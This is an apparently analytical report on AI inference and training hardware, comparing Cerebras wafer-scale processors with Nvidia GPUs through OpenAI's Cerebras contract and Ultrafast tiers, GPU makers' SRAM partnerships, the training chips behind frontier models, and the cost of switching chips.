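A fair test would run the same model at the same numerical precision on both systems. The requests should match in prompt length, answer length and the share of the prompt already in the cache, and the testers should say whether they count prompt tokens. Both systems also need recent, well-tuned software, because a baseline can go out of date within weeks. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* lists a B300 result for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that is 56% cheaper than the same platform's result from October 2, 2026.

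The main difficulty in comparing systems is that each can trade total output for speed. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison* measured this trade-off for GB300 racks running the model family that includes K2.6. The table adds SemiAnalysis' figures for the number of users and output per megawatt at the same three settings.

| Tokens a second per user | Users at once | Total tokens a second per GPU | Cost per million tokens | Total tokens a second per megawatt |
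|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | about 1,202 | 10,203 | $0.06 | 4.8 million |
| 103 | about 68 | 1,685 | $0.38 | 0.8 million |
| 143 | about 26 | 731 | $0.88 | 0.3 million |

Making each user's answer 2.3 times as fast raised the cost per token 14-fold. A fair comparison would plot this tradeoff for both GPUs and wafer-scale processors, showing output per dollar and per megawatt at each speed. For K2.6 on Cerebras, only one speed is public, 981 tokens a second, and the total output is not.

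A rough estimate can fill part of the gap. With 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, one in nine of the tokens the GPUs process is generated. Per megawatt, the GB300s therefore generate about 535,000 tokens a second at their slowest setting and 38,000 at their fastest. If Cerebras's 20 machines kept between 20 requests (one per wafer) and 61 requests (one per layer of the model) going at full speed, they would generate 36,000 to 110,000 tokens a second per megawatt, ignoring prefill. The wafers would at least roughly match the GPUs' output at the fastest setting while serving each user seven times as quickly, but would produce at most about a fifth of the GPUs' output at the slowest setting.

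The MeshRT results for Qwen3.5-35B show such a reversal within one study. These figures are for the high-output setting, with the GPU group again scaled up to about the same power.

| Measure | Six wafers | 120 H200s | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens a second for each user | 419 | 114 | Wafers, 3.7 times |
| Total tokens generated a second | 63,274 | 109,888 | GPUs, 1.7 times |
| Tokens generated per joule | 0.39 | 0.72 | GPUs, 1.8 times |
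| Prompt tokens processed a second | 261,000 | 5,284,000 | GPUs, 20 times |

At the fast setting, the ranking for total output changes back, with 6,207 tokens a second from the wafers and 3,640 from the GPUs.

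## What happened when frontier models were served on other chips

OpenAI's use of Cerebras machines is the closest thing to a field test of wafer-scale processors on frontier models. Google also serves its models on chips other than GPUs, but it designs those chips itself. OpenAI already had a large fleet of Nvidia GPUs when it bought Cerebras capacity, and since February 2026 it has had to decide which machines to use for each model. Its decisions can show whether wafer-scale processors can serve a frontier model to real customers, and whether a well-informed buyer will pay for the speed. They show much less about cost, because outsiders don't know how many tokens the machines generate.

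### The agreement for 750 megawatts

OpenAI and Cerebras signed their agreement in December 2025, and Cerebras (2026) announced it on January 14. OpenAI committed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity, delivered in stages through 2028. Xie and colleagues report that each stage runs for three to four years, extendable to five, and that OpenAI has an option on another 1.25 gigawatts, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts. To fill the first order, Cerebras has to ship about ten times as many machines by 2028 as it had ever shipped before. OpenAI wanted wafers for fast answers and did not present them as a replacement for GPUs. Sachin Katti of OpenAI described the purchase as one part of a portfolio that matches different systems to different work.

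OpenAI is also Cerebras's lender and a prospective shareholder. It lent the company $1 billion at 6% interest, and it waives the interest on any part that Cerebras repays in computing capacity or hardware. If the agreement ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay the whole balance at once. Cerebras also gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy 33.4 million shares for practically nothing. OpenAI earned 4.5 million of them by making the loan. Another 5.6 million depend on Cerebras's market value or on OpenAI's payments. The remaining 23.4 million depend on Cerebras delivering capacity, and OpenAI gets some of those only if it takes up the option. In total, OpenAI could own up to 12% of the company.

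The warrant works as a discount whose size depends on Cerebras's share price. At the $82.02 a share that Cerebras used in its accounts, the whole warrant was worth $2.74 billion, or roughly a tenth of what Xie and colleagues expect OpenAI to pay. Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026) reports that the shares were priced at $185 in the initial public offering in May and were 46% lower by the end of November. The shares covered by the warrant would have been worth $6.2 billion at the offering and $3.3 billion at the end of November. The contract therefore overstates what OpenAI is willing to pay for wafers, by an amount that nobody can know in advance.

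At the end of 2025, Cerebras had $24.6 billion of contracted revenue still to come, essentially all of it from OpenAI. This backlog includes rent, power and security at the data centres, which OpenAI reimburses and Cerebras counts as revenue. Claw Times, citing the company's prospectus, reports that Cerebras expected to receive 15% of the total, about $3.7 billion, in 2026 and 2027, and the rest later. OpenAI committed to this spending before it had offered customers any model on wafer-scale chips.

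### From a small coding model to GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's first product on wafer-scale chips, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, was much smaller than a frontier model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Debuts First Model Using Chips From Nvidia Rival Cerebras* (2026) described it as a less powerful but faster version of OpenAI's newest coding model. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark on Cerebras chips*, it was the company's first production deployment outside its usual Nvidia hardware. It was released on February 12, 2026, as a research preview, first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers.

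Xie and colleagues identify Spark as a distilled model. OpenAI gave it the design of GPT-OSS-120B, its open model with about 120 billion parameters, and trained it on the output of the full GPT-5.3-Codex, which is more than ten times larger. Spark ran at up to 2,000 tokens a second per user, which showed that Cerebras could serve OpenAI's customers at high speed. But at 4 bits per parameter its weights would fit on two wafers, so the launch didn't test whether a model spread over dozens of wafers would work. OpenAI made no larger claim for it either. *Cerebras: Giant Chips for Lightning-Fast AI* (2026), a newsletter article from that month, quotes the company as calling GPUs "foundational".

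In May, Xie and colleagues still doubted that Cerebras could serve large models economically. They noted that the largest model in regular production on its public cloud had 120 billion parameters, and that Cerebras had withdrawn Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, perhaps because they cost too much to run. To serve a model with more than a trillion parameters and a million-token context, they wrote, OpenAI would have to charge a large premium and accept high costs and speeds below 1,000 tokens a second.

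Three months later, on August 13, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service tier that ran the company's best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on wafers at up to 750 tokens a second. That is 14 times as fast as the Standard tier, which implies about 54 tokens a second for Standard. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) describes the same layout that Cerebras proposes for Kimi K3. OpenAI does not publish Sol's size, so outsiders cannot compare the 750 tokens a second with a calculated ceiling. The speed is somewhat below the 981 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured for Kimi K2.6, and it is consistent with the May forecast.

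The launch showed that OpenAI could run its most capable model on wafers for business customers, at a speed that no GPU service then offered for a comparable model. It did not show whether this was affordable, since a small preview can run at a loss. OpenAI opened Ultrafast only to selected companies, including the trading firm Jane Street, and promised wider access as capacity grew.

Er, who writes for Cerebras, also reports two tests of whole tasks. In the first, Sol Ultrafast answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, in just over 11 hours, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took more than 78. This is weak evidence about the chips, because the two models write different amounts of text for each answer and ran in different software. The second test compared two tiers of the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a set of professional work tasks called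 GDPval. The Ultrafast tier finished 5.6 times as fast as Standard with no loss of quality. If Ultrafast generated text 14 times as fast, then generation took about 88% of the time on Standard. On wafers, almost two thirds of the time would then go to running tools, reading prompts and other work that a faster chip would do little to shorten.

### GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia's GPUs

OpenAI began rolling out its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model*). Four weeks later, Astra had an Ultrafast mode too, but it ran on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the B200 and GB300. In a post on Nvidia's blog, *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, Harris (2026) reports that Ultrafast runs at up to eight times the speed of Astra's Standard mode.

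| Service | Announced | Chips | Top speed advertised | First users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | February 2026 | Cerebras | Over 1,000 tokens a second | ChatGPT Pro subscribers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | August 2026 | Cerebras | 750 tokens a second, 14 times Standard | Selected companies |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | October 2026 | Nvidia Blackwell | 8 times Standard | API customers, eligible ChatGPT Work and Codex users |

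Harris gives no number of tokens per second, so it is unclear how close the GPUs came to the wafers' speed. If Astra's Standard mode ran at 54 tokens a second, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did, eight times that would be about 430. That is plausible for GPUs, since LMSYS reached 423 with Kimi K3 on GB300s. Astra would need a Standard speed of about 94 to match the wafers' 750. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol may also differ a good deal in size.

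Cerebras's shares lost about 20% in the week ending Friday, October 2, and reached their lowest price since the company's listing. Accounts differ on which model caused the fall. 杨's *Cerebras涨超10%，Altman称其是OpenAI的“密切合作伙伴”*, citing CNBC, names GPT-6.1 Sol and reports that OpenAI had chosen Nvidia's GPUs for its Ultrafast mode. Nvidia's own post mentions only GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have launched fast modes for both models within a few days, or one account may have mixed up the names. Nvidia's post went online on Thursday evening, after the American stock markets had closed, so it could have influenced only Friday's trading. Expectations had also been high. On September 25, the Chinese financial site that published 杨's article carried a report that OpenAI was planning a $500 subscription for its fastest services, possibly with Cerebras capacity.

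On Friday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Cerebras a "close partner" and wrote that the two companies were still working together on speed. Cerebras shares rose as much as 9.5% on Monday, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Called Cerebras a 'Close Partner.' Its Stock Surged* (2026). Altman's remark is weak evidence about OpenAI's plans, since OpenAI holds a warrant to buy Cerebras shares and gains when they rise.

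Which model got the fast mode on GPUs matters for more than the share price. GPT-6.1 Sol appears from its name to be a successor to the model that Cerebras was serving, so if the fast mode was for Sol, OpenAI had moved a product line away from wafers. Astra belongs to a different line, so if the fast mode was for Astra, Cerebras lost at most a possible new order.

In either case, OpenAI sold its fastest tier on GPUs within two months of launching it on wafers. Investors feared that GPUs had caught up, and OpenAI's engineers partly supported this view. Philippe Tillet, who leads the company's inference work, credited Nvidia's tools and documentation with making OpenAI's models very good at programming Blackwell chips, and said that Astra could write the fast kernels itself. The hardware was not new, so most of the gain presumably came from software. LMSYS's and TileRT's results with open models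 make this credible. An AI model that writes good kernels could in principle write them for wafers too, but it would have far less published code and documentation to learn from.

Analysts at Citi disagreed with the market and left their revenue forecasts through 2028 unchanged. 杨 reports that they expect frontier laboratories to launch each new model on their in-house chips and later move it to outside capacity such as Cerebras's cloud. The history of GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with this. Cerebras was already testing the model on wafers on July 10, five weeks before the preview, so preparing a large model for wafers can take at least that long. Astra's fast mode appeared only four weeks after the model. On this view, GPUs had the advantage of being ready first, and a later move of Astra to wafers would support the analysts' expectation.

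A shortage of wafers may be a simpler explanation for the choice. OpenAI restricted the August preview because it lacked capacity, whereas it offered Astra's fast mode to a much broader group from the start. In November, Cerebras's chief executive said that demand for Ultrafast far exceeded capacity and had forced OpenAI to limit usage, according to Sina Finance's *Cerebras首席执行官：公司难以满足OpenAI Ultrafast容量要求* (2026). A chief executive has good reason to talk up demand, but the usage limits are hard to explain without a real shortage. According to the same report, Ultrafast runs partly on Cerebras chips, so six weeks after the sell-off OpenAI was using both kinds of hardware for its fastest tier.

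The evidence fits a combination of these explanations better than any one of them. GPUs became fast enough for OpenAI to sell them under the same product name, and Cerebras did not have enough machines to take the whole job. It will remain unclear whether the wafers are still much faster until someone times the same OpenAI model on both systems. OpenAI still uses wafers, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim that GPUs have made them unnecessary. However, a buyer bound by contract to take 750 megawatts would probably use them even if it regretted the purchase.

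### What OpenAI pays and what the service costs

The contract suggests a price of roughly $2.40 to $9.60 per million tokens for a model the size of Kimi K2.6. If the $24.6 billion backlog covers 750 megawatts for three to four years, OpenAI pays $8 million to $11 million a year for each megawatt. Based on the earlier estimate for 20 machines, a megawatt of CS-3 machines might generate 36,000 to 110,000 tokens a second on a model of that size, or 1.1 to 3.5 trillion a year if run continuously.

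SemiAnalysis' cost estimates for the same model family on GB300 racks, with one generated token for every eight prompt tokens, come to about $0.54 per million generated tokens at 63 tokens a second per user and about $7.90 at 143. OpenAI would therefore pay between four and eighteen times as much for wafers as for GPUs at their slowest setting. Wafers would cost about as much as GPUs at their fastest setting, but would be nearly seven times as fast for each user.

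This estimate could understate the cost of wafers relative to GPUs, because it includes the cost of processing prompts for the GPUs but not for the wafers. It also assumes that the wafers are never idle; if they were busy half the time, their price per token would double. GPT-5.6 Sol may also be much larger than K2.6 and need more wafers for each stream of tokens. Two other factors could make the estimate overstate the relative cost of wafers. The warrant lowers OpenAI's real price, and the Cerebras figures include any profit the company makes, while the GPU figures are estimates of cost alone.

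That profit is small so far. Cerebras had a gross margin of 20% in the third quarter of 2026, when analysts had expected 35.7%, according to Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). Direct costs took about 80 cents of every dollar of revenue, before research and administration. The margin could be low because a company that is opening data centres often pays for space before the machines in it earn anything, and because reimbursed rent and power raise revenue without adding profit. It therefore doesn't establish that wafers are expensive to run or that Cerebras sells them for too little. The margin also combines OpenAI's service with other customers' business and hardware sales, so it can't be used to work out what a token on GPT-5.6 Sol costs to produce.

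The published margin probably also leaves out part of the discount to customers, because Cerebras's "core" results exclude the cost of customer warrants. The Energy Mag's *Cerebras Systems Details Q2 2026 Results* gives second-quarter revenue of $209.9 million on the core measure and $180.1 million under standard accounting rules. If warrants make up most of the difference, Cerebras returned up to 14% of its core revenue to customers as shares.

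OpenAI has not said what share of its tokens comes from wafers, but the available figures suggest it is small. In the third quarter, Cerebras earned about $145 million from everything other than hardware sales. If all of that came from OpenAI at the contract's average price, 53 to 71 megawatts would be in operation, less than a tenth of the 750. The true number could differ if the early stages are priced differently. In August, Cerebras had secured 600 megawatts of data-centre space, but leased space may not have machines running in it yet. Wafers could therefore be important for OpenAI's most expensive tier while generating only a small fraction of its output.

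### How the GPU makers adopted the rival design

Nvidia moved into fast SRAM chips before Cerebras had served any OpenAI model. It made a deal with Groq worth about $20 billion in December 2025, the same month OpenAI and Cerebras signed their agreement. Xie and colleagues, longtime critics of SRAM-based machines, say the deal changed their minds because the leading GPU maker was willing to pay so much for a design that competes with its own memory system. At its developer conference in the spring, Nvidia presented a system in which GPUs and Groq's chips split the work of inference.

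Groq's chips give Nvidia a product that competes with Cerebras. A customer that finds GPUs too slow for decode can add LP30 chips from the same supplier, with the same sales channels and support. The purchase also suggests that Nvidia did not expect better GPU software to be enough for the fastest services. The $20 billion price does not prove that the design will pay off, because a company with Nvidia's profits could reasonably spend that much to protect itself against a competitor that might succeed.

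AMD took a cheaper route than Nvidia by agreeing with Cerebras in late July 2026 to split inference between the two companies' chips. *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode* (Amir, 2026) contrasts this partnership with Nvidia's purchase. By mid-November, AMD's GPUs were handling prefill for customers in the live deployment that Talpade describes. Amazon chose a similar arrangement for its cloud, with its Trainium3 chips handling prefill and Cerebras's CS-3 systems handling decode, according to The Energy Mag.

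On December 1, 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras also announced a multiyear collaboration that pairs GB300 racks for prefill with CS-3 systems for decode. Nvidia's open-source program Dynamo schedules the requests. *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job* (Peddie, 2026) reports that a Cerebras program called KVPortal transfers the KV cache between the machines. Nvidia says that Cerebras's cloud will offer the combination before the end of the year and that installation in customers' own data centres has begun. In 2027, the companies plan to combine Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, with the CS-4 and CS-5.

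A fixed ratio of prefill chips to decode chips can leave machines idle when demand changes. The design reduces this risk because operators can switch the GPUs between prefill and other jobs. The wafers have no second use, so they are more likely to sit idle.

Cerebras's shares rose about 26% on the news, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026). Nvidia's rose around 3%, and Inquisitr cites the financial magazine Barron's as saying that Cerebras had turned its biggest threat into an ally. Investors evidently expect Cerebras to sell more wafers with Nvidia's help than in competition with it, but the rise in its share price provides no new evidence about the chips' speed or cost.

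The collaboration carries little risk for Nvidia. Nvidia describes the joint system as a product for the premium end of the inference market, which leaves the much larger volume of ordinary requests to GPUs alone. It also sells the prefill hardware whether a customer generates tokens on Groq's chips or Cerebras's, so if wafers do well, each new joint system still brings orders for GPU racks.

The joint system answers faster than GPUs alone can, but its buyers still have to join Nvidia's queue. They could avoid it only by choosing one of the pairings with AMD's or Amazon's chips.

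## Which frontier models have been trained without Nvidia GPUs

Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and Anthropic trains Claude on a mixture of TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. No developer has announced a frontier model trained on wafer-scale machines. OpenAI bought its wafers to serve models, and there is no sign that it has trained one on them.

Companies use "trained" for several kinds of work. Pretraining is the longest stage, in which thousands of chips work in step through trillions of tokens. Later training adapts the network with selected examples and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is partly inference, because the model writes answers and learns from their scores. Developers can use different chips for pretraining, later training and serving. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026)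 mentions BLOOMChat, a model with 176 billion parameters, as an example of training on chips from the start-up SambaNova. But SambaNova started from BLOOM, which a research consortium had already pretrained on Nvidia A100s.

### Gemini, Claude and GPT-6 Astra

Google gives the clearest disclosure, stating in its model cards for Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) that it trained both models on TPUs. It trained the Gemini 2.5 family on several groups of 8,960 fifth-generation TPUs each, spread across more than one data centre. On paper, each group could do as much 16-bit arithmetic as about 1,800 Nvidia B200s.

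Google's model cards do not separate pretraining from later training, and they do not rule out that Google ran some experiments on the GPUs it also owns. But Epoch AI estimates that Google had more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs, so it did not need GPUs for its largest training runs. Google's newer models were very probably trained on TPUs too, although one model's card does not prove how later models were trained.

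This record is hard to reconcile with a statement in Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy's letter to shareholders, quoted in Semafor's *Amazon takes a jab at Nvidia over chips shift* (2026): "Virtually all AI thus far has been done on NVIDIA chips". Jassy then announced a shift away from Nvidia, which sounds larger if nobody had already begun it. Still, his description fits most developers, and Amazon itself used Nvidia hardware alongside Trainium to train its Nova Pro model.

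Anthropic's experience is more relevant to other developers, because Anthropic buys its computing power from outside suppliers. When it announced a 2026 agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom, Anthropic said it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and called Amazon its primary training partner. In a separate announcement with Amazon, Anthropic said it uses over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. A Trainium2 does about 0.67 PFLOP/s of dense 16-bit arithmetic, so a million match roughly 300,000 B200s on paper. Project Rainier, a cluster that Amazon built with Anthropic, had nearly half a million Trainium2 chips at launch, according to Amazon. That is equivalent to up to 150,000 B200s, enough for a frontier training run.

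It is less clear which chips Anthropic used to train each Claude model. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Research and development includes many experiments as well as final training runs, so Anthropic could truthfully say it trains on Trainium even if it had pretrained a particular model on TPUs or GPUs.

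Anthropic also continues to buy Nvidia capacity. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes deals made between May and October 2026 for up to $120.5 billion of computing on Nvidia GPUs owned by SpaceX. Claude is good evidence that alternative accelerators can do a large part of frontier training, but not that Anthropic could have managed without Nvidia.

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia hardware. The company said this was its largest training run, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that Huang identified them as Grace Blackwell GPUs. PC Gamer gives Huang's figure as 100,000 server racks, which must be a mistake, because at 72 GPUs a rack the run would have drawn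 more than 7 gigawatts. In the same article, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, refers to 100,000 GPUs.

Neither company has said how the work was split between pretraining and later training. If the run lasted three months and the GPUs reached half their peak 16-bit rate, it took about 9 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI hasn't published the run's length or the rate the GPUs reached, so this estimate is only a rough point of comparison for the smaller models below.

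### Models trained on Huawei's Ascend

Huawei has documented its own models in the most detail. It reported pretraining Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model from April 2025, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. That comes to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a quarter of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B the year before and about an eightieth of the yardstick for GPT-6 Astra.

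A month later, Huawei described Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active. Huawei trained it on about 6,000 Ascend chips, which processed 1.46 million tokens a second at 30% of their peak arithmetic rate. At that speed, 15 trillion tokens would take about four months. In Huawei's tests, the model performed comparably to DeepSeek-R1, then one of the best open models. These runs show that Ascend chips can pretrain a large and competent model, though the runs were far smaller than the largest American ones.

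A developer's account of its hardware can also be incomplete. In July 2025, an anonymous analysis alleged that another Huawei model, Pangu Pro MoE, reused weights from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Huawei denied this. If the allegation were true, some of the model's pretraining would have happened on whatever chips Alibaba used.

There is less evidence from outside Huawei. Among notable laboratories, Ríos and colleagues found only one, Zhipu AI, that names Ascend in its own training documents. One of the models Zhipu says it trained on Ascend, GLM-Image, is an image generator with about 16 billion parameters, much smaller than Zhipu's main language models.

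DeepSeek, the best-known case of a return to Nvidia, trained its V3 model entirely on Nvidia chips. According to a 2025 Tom's Hardware report cited by Ríos and colleagues, Chinese authorities then urged the company to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. After several failures, DeepSeek reportedly went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference. People familiar with the attempt blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and weaker software. These problems went beyond the speed of each chip, and a larger supply of the same chips would not have solved them.

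DeepSeek apparently tried again with V4, which it trained on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips and serves on Huawei's Ascend 950, according to reports that Ríos and colleagues collected. DeepSeek has not disclosed this in its model card or technical report, and nobody outside the company knows which stages of training used Ascend. V4 would represent much less progress since R2 if Huawei's chips handled only the later stages of training than if they handled pretraining.

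| Model | Training chips | Source | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | TPUs | Google's model card | Firm, without a breakdown by stage |
| Anthropic's Claude family | Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs | Anthropic | Firm for the family, without a breakdown by model or stage |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | More than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs | OpenAI and Nvidia, through Axios and Revell | Firm: buyer and seller agree |
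| DeepSeek V4 | Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend | Reports collected by Ríos and colleagues | Weak: no confirmation from DeepSeek |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE | About 6,000 Ascend chips | Huawei | Firm about the chips, but the model was never the leader |

### What developers have trained on Cerebras machines

Cerebras sold its machines for training before it entered the inference business in August 2024. Its main demonstration was Cerebras-GPT, a family of open models with up to 13 billion parameters that it trained in 2023 on a cluster of 16 CS-2 systems. At the WSE-2's full dense rate, the cluster could have done the arithmetic for the largest model in about two days.

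Jais, a family of Arabic and English models, followed later that year. Cerebras developed it with an Abu Dhabi university and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that was Cerebras's largest customer. The table gives estimates of training operations, using the usual rule of six per parameter per token, and compares each model with a frontier or near-frontier model of the same period. GPT-4's figure is an estimate from outside OpenAI.

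| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Training operations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT | 2023 | 13 billion | 257 billion | 2.0 × 10²² | About a thousandth of GPT-4 |
| Jais | 2023 | 13 billion | 395 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About a 700th of GPT-4 |
| Jais, larger version | 2024 | 30 billion | 1.6 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | About a 130th of Llama 3.1 405B |

Cerebras and its partners released Jais 2, with up to 70 billion parameters, in December 2025. Even if they used as much text as Meta did for Llama 3 70B, training would have taken about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a hundredth of the yardstick for GPT-6 Astra. The models had grown considerably, but the gap to the frontier was still around a factor of 100 or more.

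The size of the machines explains part of this gap. Condor Galaxy 1, the cluster G42 and Cerebras built in 2023, had 64 CS-2 systems. Running at half its dense rate for three months, it could have done about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of GPT-4's estimated total. Cerebras's partners also wanted good Arabic models, which have far less text to train on than English ones, and not necessarily the largest models they could train. These runs show that weight streaming works in practice for models of moderate size, as the calculations on batch size and bandwidth suggest, but they cannot show how far wafers would scale if a customer bought thousands of them.

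### Hugging Face's audit of open models

Frontier models are few and their developers disclose little about them, so open models allow a wider survey. Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models, published the audit by Ríos and colleagues in June 2026. It covered roughly the 4,000 most-downloaded models as of early May. A program searched each model's card and any linked paper or code repository for terms that point to a chip maker. Strong evidence, such as a mention of CUDA, could be enough to classify a model. When the evidence was weaker, a language model made the classification.

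| Evidence found | Models | Share of 3,876 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,581 | 41% |
| No recoverable sign of any chip | at least 1,550 | at least 40% |
| Only other makers' chips | at most about 745 | at most 19% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two rows. On these figures, at least two thirds of the models with any evidence about their training hardware show signs of Nvidia chips. Most of the models that show signs of TPUs are Google's own.

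The method probably exaggerates some of these shares. Model cards often include sample code for running the finished model on an Nvidia GPU, and that code contains the word CUDA no matter which chips the developer used for training. The audit also counts references to Amazon's Inferentia and Apple's MLX as evidence about training, but Amazon designed Inferentia for inference, and many people use MLX only to run models on a Mac.

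The audit counts every model equally, regardless of the computing power used to train it, so a small fine-tuned model counts as much as one that took months on thousands of chips. It did not cover Cerebras or SambaNova, so it cannot be used to estimate how many open models were trained on wafer-scale chips. Disclosure of training hardware is no better for proprietary models. Ríos and colleagues cite a database of notable models that lists the hardware for only 38% of the proprietary ones.

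### The cost of moving to another chip

Software helps explain why so many developers stay with Nvidia. About 85% of AI researchers and developers write their programs in PyTorch, according to Amazon's article *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer* (Schultz, 2026). Schultz concedes that moving to new chips used to mean rewriting and revalidating code that had taken months to perfect. Amazon's solution is TorchNeuron, which lets existing PyTorch code run on Trainium after a change to one setting. Amazon scheduled TorchNeuron's open-source release for October 20, 2026.

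Once a program runs on a new chip, engineers still have to make it run fast. The chip's compiler, which translates the model into instructions, may produce fast code only for common operations, so engineers have to write kernels for unusual ones. They also have to divide the model again, because the best division depends on each chip's memory and the speed of its links. Anthropic has gone further and built software that assigns work to Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Forlini quotes Anthropic's prospectus as saying that this took "years of significant investment". A start-up with one model to train would have trouble justifying that expense.

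Revalidation is necessary because different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the order matter. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the answer is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, the answer is 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs such sums billions of times. Ríos and colleagues cite research in which accuracy varied by up to 9% and answer length by 9,000 tokens, partly because of the hardware.

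They also cite a test in which the model GLM-4.6 scored from about 0% to 85% on the same science questions, depending on which company served it. Faulty settings or cut-off answers are a more likely cause of the near-zero score than rounding, which could not plausibly push a model so far below the 25% or so that guessing would earn on a multiple-choice test. The test is therefore weak evidence about chips, though it does show how badly a move to a new system can go.

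Small numerical differences cause particular trouble in reinforcement learning. If wafers generate the practice answers and GPUs update the weights, the two systems assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The GPUs then update a model slightly different from the one that generated the answers, which can make training unstable. Engineers can correct for the mismatch, but the extra work makes wafers less appealing for the part of training where fast decoding should help most.

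Serving is easier to move to a new chip than pretraining. It needs no backward pass, and engineers can compare the new system's answers with the old one's before customers see them. A subtle error in pretraining may go unnoticed for weeks while the model learns less than it should. Developers therefore have a reason to try a new chip for serving first, as OpenAI did with Cerebras, and to keep pretraining on hardware they trust.

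### Graphcore, Dojo and the programmes that lasted

Graphcore, a British company founded in 2016, raised about $700 million to build a processor that, like Cerebras's, relied on SRAM. Investors valued it at around $2.8 billion in 2020. In 2022 it had revenue of $2.7 million and lost over $200 million. The Japanese investor SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million. Graphcore's second-generation chip held 0.9 GB of SRAM, so storing the 2.8 TB of weights, gradients and optimiser state needed to train GPT-3 would have taken more than 3,000 chips. Graphcore attached ordinary memory to hold the rest, but the connection to it was much slower.

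Graphcore built several generations of chips and had its own compiler staff, but it lacked a large customer that would keep buying while the software matured. Its customers could easily go back to Nvidia, and the shift to much larger language models made the chip's small memory a bigger handicap.

Tesla had plenty of money and a workload of its own, which was training its driving software on video from its cars. It announced the Dojo supercomputer for this purpose in 2021. Dojo was partly a wafer-scale design, because each module joined 25 separately made chips with a total of 11 GB of SRAM. But Tesla kept buying Nvidia GPUs, and by the end of 2024 it had a cluster of about 50,000 H100s. In August 2025 it disbanded the Dojo team after about 20 engineers had left for a start-up. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said it made no sense to divide resources between two chip designs, and Tesla concentrated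 on the chips for its cars and robots. In January 2026, Musk said that work on a third version of Dojo would resume.

Capital and an in-house workload are therefore not enough. Google had both, but it also kept developing new designs, from its first TPU for training in 2017 to the eighth generation by 2026. Its researchers wrote their models for TPUs from early on, so switching to GPUs would also have required porting them.

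Amazon found a similar customer in Anthropic, in which it has invested heavily. Amazon reports that engineers from Anthropic and from Annapurna Labs, its chip unit, talk almost daily, and that experience from training Claude shapes the next chips. Jassy writes in his letter to shareholders that Trainium3 offers 30 to 40% better performance for its price than Trainium2, and that customers have reserved much of Trainium4 about 18 months before it becomes widely available. Such commitments let a chip maker survive one disappointing generation. Export controls give Huawei's customers a different reason to persist, by limiting their access to Nvidia's best chips.

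Graphcore and Dojo seem to have mainly lacked a customer with strong reasons to stay, but this argument rests on a few cases chosen after their outcomes were known. Intel had capital, compiler engineers and the chip designs it acquired with Nervana and Habana, but still did not win a leading AI developer as a customer. Amazon and Google could also absorb years of losses that would have put a start-up out of business, so their success may be due more to their wealth than to their decisions about chips.

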